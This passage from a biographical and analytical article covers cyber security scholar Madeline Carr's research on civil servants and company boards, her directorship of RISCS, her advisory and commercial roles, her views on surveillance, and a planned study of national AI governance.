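Carr also studied the civil servants who advise ministers on cyber security. The project, which cost £480,000 or £500,000 depending on the source, was one of six that joined RISCS in 2017 under a funding call on the human side of security. According to Coventry University, research on human behaviour in cyber security tends to concentrate on ordinary users, but civil servants' advice shapes the national response. Coventry lists Siraj Shaikh as principal investigator, while Carr is listed in that role in the team's slides, with Shaikh as co-investigator. Each probably led the work at their own university.

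An adviser may have to compare a secret briefing, an academic paper and a report from a security software company, and the three may disagree. Sneha Dawda, Carr and three colleagues proposed a way to compare such sources in *An Evidence Quality Assessment Model for Cyber Security Policymaking* (2018). They drew on earlier research and semi-structured interviews with British policy advisers to list attributes that affect the quality of evidence. They then used these attributes to place each piece of evidence on a two-dimensional map, so that an adviser could compare it with the rest.

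The team presented the model in March 2018, about five months after the project began, and illustrated it with a sample of sources, which showed that it could sort evidence. To find out whether it improves advice, researchers would need a further test, such as giving two groups of officials the same conflicting reports but only one group the model.

By December 2019 Carr and colleagues had completed 15 interviews and an online survey with 69 respondents. The slides describe the participants as government policy specialists, but by their own breakdown only 44% belonged to the government, or about 30 people if that figure refers to the survey. Respondents also rated their own expertise, which they may have misjudged. The survey is useful because outsiders seldom reach this group, but it is too small to represent British officials in general.

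Researchers usually need inside help to reach such people. *Cybersecurity and the politics of knowledge production*, a forum by several scholars in the field, points out that researchers depend on policy practitioners for access. The NCSC was a partner in the evidence project, and a researcher who needs an agency's cooperation has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Carr's attack on the public–private partnership shows that she was willing to criticise government policy, but she made it before these collaborations began.

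### Company boards

If companies buy only as much security as makes commercial sense, their security depends heavily on how their boards assess the risk. Carr led a £1 million project on this question with researchers from UCL, Reading and Coventry. According to Computer Weekly's *UK cyber experts to support global company boards*, they planned to study how boards assess cyber risk, whether a board's composition and lines of responsibility matter, and how investor pressure affects its decisions. They also planned to evaluate training for directors. The partners included the NCSC and Resilia, a company that sells cyber security training and so had a commercial interest in the training evaluation.

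The team expected its first results from September 2019 and planned to finish a year later. Published findings are hard to trace. The question about investors is directly relevant to Carr's 2016 article, in which she argued that shareholders' interests limit what a company will spend on security. Investors who worried enough about cyber attacks could raise that limit without any new law.

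## Directing RISCS, advising, and speaking on technology and AI

Carr directed the research institute RISCS from 2018 to 2022, and her studies of civil servants and company boards were part of its wider research. RISCS coordinates research by academics at many British universities and brings them together with officials and companies. According to its *About Us*, it was the first academic institute in the UK to focus on the overall security of organisations. RISCS's *Annual Report 2020* describes a project that found that software developers thought about security only while writing code themselves, and put too much trust in other people's code.

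The Log4J scare showed why such habits matter. Log4J is free software that many apps and services use to record their activity, and shortly before Christmas 2021 it turned out to have a serious flaw. Carr pointed out that developers who reuse code with an undetected error also copy the error.

RISCS began in October 2012 with £3.8 million over three and a half years. The money came from GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), the business department and EPSRC, which funds university engineering research. They wanted evidence to help establish how secure an organisation is and how it can make better decisions about security. RISCS's *Annual Report 2019* lists 39 projects and 202 academic publications between 2013 and 2019, along with official guidance that drew on the research. That guidance includes the NCSC's advice on passwords in 2015, so part of this record predates Carr's directorship.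 By her time, most of the funding came from the government's National Cyber Security Programme. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, funds the institute today.

Angela Sasse founded RISCS and directed it until Carr took over in March 2018. Carr announced her departure four years later in RISCS's *Annual Report 2021*, saying she wanted to concentrate on her own research again. Her deputy, Tristan Caulfield, became director on 1 April 2022. In January 2023 the institute moved to the University of Bristol, where Genevieve Liveley runs it from the Department of Classics. She was still director when RISCS published its 2024/25 report. Outdated biographies on The Org and REPHRAIN's page still list Carr as director, and the one on The Org also uses a version of the institute's old name.

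### What changed under Carr

RISCS's old name was the Research Institute in Science of Cyber Security. In the annual report for 2019, Carr announced that "Sociotechnical" would replace "Science". She wrote that evidence and rigorous methods remained central, but that the new name described RISCS's research more clearly. This seems fair, since a "science of cyber security" could just as well mean research on encryption or computer chips.

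She also organised the research into themes. The first four, introduced in 2019, were leadership and culture, cybercrime, secure software development, and digital responsibility, which includes whether some people get left behind as services move online. A fifth, on how people anticipate future threats, followed in March 2020. In 2021 RISCS added two more, on the international side of cyber security and on measuring risk.

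The themes matched a list of research problems that the NCSC's sociotechnical group had drawn up, and nearly every theme had both an academic lead and one from the NCSC. This made officials more likely to use the results, and it also gave the main government customer for the research a large say in the questions.

The academic leads were the new RISCS fellows. Carr explained that a director could organise everything while the community was small, but that it had outgrown this arrangement. RISCS chose the fellows by competition and gave each a budget and administrative support. They started in April 2020, a week after the first Covid lockdown began, alongside five one-year projects on the economics of cyber security. Carr had prepared for those projects with workshops in April 2019 on legal liability and on whether insurers could push customers to manage cyber risk better. This was close to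 her earlier work on companies' incentives.

The fellows used different methods. Maria Bada interviewed victims of online crime and professionals who deal with them. Ruth Massie compared the security advice that middle managers receive from universities, industry and government, some of which is contradictory. Liveley, then the fellow for anticipation, helped write fictional news stories about cyber attacks on cars, so that company boards could look for weaknesses in their plans before a real attack.

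Carr also put more effort into reaching officials. In June 2019 RISCS helped to run a workshop on why technical researchers avoid working with policymakers, and in January 2020 Florence Greatrix joined as a policy specialist. Greatrix organised "policy sandpits", workshops where officials helped to choose research questions before the research began. The first four attracted 80 people, including 24 officials from eight departments and agencies. At one in July 2021, participants picked questions that existing government surveys could answer. This led to a RISCS competition for early-career researchers, and the winning paper examined when businesses report cybercrime. The figures RISCS published cover only attendance, so they don't show whether the research changed any policy.

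The international theme was the closest to Carr's discipline. RUSI credits her with developing a research programme on cyber security in international relations at the institute, although Tim Stevens, the fellow for the theme, led the work. It began with a one-day workshop in February 2021, at which officials from the NCSC, the digital ministry and the Foreign Office described their priorities. Participants identified five areas for research: geopolitics, the international economy, global governance, diplomacy and cyber conflict. A later mapping of the field under the theme found more than 100 researchers at over three dozen universities, working in subjects from law to geography, mostly in relative isolation.

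A second workshop, in January 2022, considered how EU cyber security policy still affects Britain, which no longer helps to make it after Brexit. Participants discussed regulation, technological sovereignty and European partnerships. By the time Carr left, the theme had produced a network and an agenda but no findings. She thought the war in Ukraine showed why the theme was needed. She wrote in 2022 that nobody doubts where a tank or a missile comes from, but that a government can plausibly deny a cyber attack or use private hackers to carry it out, and the confusion could lead to escalation.

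Carr made these changes with her advisory board and Helen L, the NCSC official who was the institute's technical director. She also wrote much of the published account of them, so better evidence of their value is that her successors kept the fellowships. RISCS's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) describes new fellows for subjects such as sustainability and culture, and the institute later added associate fellowships for early-career researchers. Liveley herself had been one of the first five fellows.

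### Other leadership and advisory roles

Biographical notes on Carr rarely include start dates for her other roles, so the dates below come from the few dated pages and from each organisation's history.

| Role | Dates on record |
|---|---|
| Adviser to an Australian army command and two senators | No later than 2016 |
| Deputy director, REPHRAIN | By June 2023, and still in November 2023 |
| Deputy director, then co-director, UCL doctoral training centre in cyber security | Deputy director on a page from June 2023; co-director by November 2023 |
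| Director, UCL technology policy lab | By June 2023 |
| Member of a World Economic Forum council and chair of its group on IoT security | Member by June 2023; chair in 2022 or later |
| Advisory board, Digital Security by Design | Between 2019 and 2025 |
| Non-executive director, Talion | 2021 or later |
| Senior associate fellow, RUSI | 2022 or later |
| Advisory board, RUSI's partnership on responsible cyber behaviour | September 2023 or later |

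Carr's earliest advisory work was in Australia. According to Truthout, she advised what the site calls the Australian Army Joint Forces Command and two senators, Christine Milne and Scott Ludlam, on cyber security and social networking technology.

Some of Carr's later advice to British public bodies came out of her study of civil servants. Her team had designed a game in which officials used invented evidence to respond to a worsening cyber attack. The ministry for local government then asked the team to help run an exercise for several agencies in Westminster in January 2019. That May, the London Resilience Group and the London Fire Brigade asked for help with a workshop on a cyber attack with physical effects. In autumn 2019, Carr also joined a British government mission to Singapore, where she met the national cyber security agency and discussed joint research.

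Two of her roles at UCL are with the doctoral centre, which trains researchers from several disciplines to work on cyber security, and the policy lab. The World Economic Forum says the lab helps policymakers keep up with the speed at which people adopt digital technology. She is, or was, also deputy director of REPHRAIN, the centre on privacy and online harms. UTS credits her team with several international comparisons of technology policy, internet governance and human rights online, but does not name them.

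Carr continued her PETRAS research on connected devices through her role at the World Economic Forum. RUSI describes her as a member of the Forum's Global Council on the Connected World, which REPHRAIN names slightly differently, and as chair of a cross-sector group on IoT security. The Forum's own biography of her does not mention the council, and no publication by the group is on record, so the group's influence is hard to judge.

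Her work with RUSI is about how states behave in cyberspace. The think tank launched its Global Partnership for Responsible Cyber Behaviour in September 2023, as Sims reported in Security Matters. The partnership connects more than 70 scholars, experts and institutions. RUSI's *Global Partnership for Responsible Cyber Behaviour (GP-RCB)* explains that tensions between the leading states make it hard to agree on cyber norms, and that little information exists on how most countries approach them. The partnership therefore studies what different countries consider responsible in practice.

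Carr sits on the advisory board, which comments on the partnership's activities and aims. In 2015 she criticised the narrow membership of bodies that speak for companies and civil society in internet governance. This nine-member board is more varied. It includes members from an Indian think tank and the African Union's development agency, although several others come from American or European institutions.

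Digital Security by Design was a much larger and more technical programme. UKRI, the government's research funding body, started it in 2019 with £70 million, later added £13.5 million and counted another £270 million in industry investment. Its engineers developed processors that restrict which parts of a computer's memory a program can use, so that a common kind of programming error does less damage. The programme ended in 2025. RUSI lists Carr as a member of the programme's advisory board but does not describe her contribution. The programme may have wanted a scholar of politics among its advisers because manufacturers still have to adopt such processors.

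Carr is a non-executive director of Talion, which gives her a commercial interest in the field she studies. Talion monitors its customers' computer networks for attacks and responds to them. Its managers bought the business from the defence company BAE Systems in 2020 and renamed it Talion in February 2021, according to The Stack's *BAE Systems spins-off MSSP* (2021). In her role, Carr would help oversee the managers without running the company herself.

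Talion has used Carr's position to attract customers. In Times Higher Education's *Talion Hub*, a promotional page for universities, the company credits its "unique insights" into higher education to close collaboration with her. It also sells to company boards, whose decisions she has researched. SecurityBrief UK's *Talion names Keven Knight CEO & expands Agentic SOC* (2026) reported in March that the company was linking its monitoring service more closely to board oversight. It is unclear whether Carr was still a director by then.

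Nothing suggests that the directorship influenced her research, and her study of boards was due to finish in 2020, before the company became Talion. The post is still relevant to readers of her work on corporate security. RUSI and The Org mention it, but her biographies from REPHRAIN, the World Economic Forum and UTS do not.

### Technical remedies for political problems

In March 2014 Carr wrote about online surveillance for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The year before, Edward Snowden had revealed how widely the US National Security Agency and GCHQ were monitoring ordinary people. In a video talk to a festival in Texas, he had since asked people who build websites and online services to defend their users by developing better encryption and persuading their companies to offer it to everyone.

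Good arguments support this remedy. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it works even when a government ignores its own laws. Tools such as Tor, which hides a user's identity online, already helped people determined to stay private, but most people had neither the skill nor the inclination to use them. Companies could build protection into the products everyone used, and Carr agreed that their innovation could help. Encryption can also protect foreigners, an advantage she did not discuss. Political oversight mainly protects a country's own citizens, but the NSA also monitored people abroad who had no vote in American elections.

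Carr objected that Snowden, as an engineer, was offering technical solutions to "essentially political problems". She called this response common and rational, but thought it ignored people's mixed feelings about whether companies or states should protect their civil liberties. Google and Facebook already collected personal data in return for free services and used it to sell advertising, and few users understood what happened to it. Encryption does not solve that problem when the company holds the key. She asked who was watching these companies.

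She was equally doubtful about self-regulation. Google, Yahoo and Facebook belonged to the Global Network Initiative, an industry-led organisation with standards for handling government demands for data. Carr asked where it had been during Prism, the NSA programme that Snowden exposed. She concluded that people needed accountable, representative political processes, and that the market was unlikely to provide a lasting solution. She later objected on similar grounds to leaving critical infrastructure to self-regulating networks of companies.

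The article explains what companies lack more convincingly than what should replace them. Carr did not say which institution could hold the intelligence agencies to account, and the democratic governments she had in mind were the ones doing the monitoring. GCHQ was among the agencies whose accountability worried her, and four years later she took charge of an institute that it had helped to fund from the start. Her statements in the annual reports for 2019 to 2021 do not discuss surveillance by intelligence agencies, though such criticism would be unlikely in a report to funders and partners.

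In 2020 Carr returned to the limits of engineering when she compared the systems that governments used to trace people who might have caught Covid. In some places most people complied out of a sense of social responsibility, while in others they faced harsh penalties, and only some of the systems provoked a debate about privacy. She concluded that success depended "only in part on engineering". She named no countries and gave no figures, so her conclusion is an informed observation rather than a research finding.

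She did not think political remedies were easy either. Writing about the UK's Online Safety Bill in 2022, she warned that people might be wrong about what they needed from the law. Lawmakers had to avoid unforeseen harm and write rules that would outlast the next cycle of innovation.

### Comparing how countries govern AI

On 7 November 2023 the University of Technology Sydney announced that Carr would spend six months as a fellow at its Human Technology Institute. She planned to study why countries such as the United States, China and Australia govern AI differently. She would examine how each country's expectations, fears and hopes about the technology affected its policies and regulations.

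The plan extended the method of her book to a new technology and to other countries. It could have answered Ana Stuparu's criticism that the book needed an international comparison. It also raised a problem that Carr had avoided in her study of public–private partnerships by comparing two similar countries. If China regulates AI differently, the cause could be its political system or the structure of its industry rather than its beliefs about the technology. Comparing Australia with the United States may help a little, since both are democracies but Australia has a much smaller AI industry.

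Carr does not appear to have published any results from the fellowship or made a public statement about AI between 2024 and 2026. She has no known public position on the risk that AI could cause human extinction or on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
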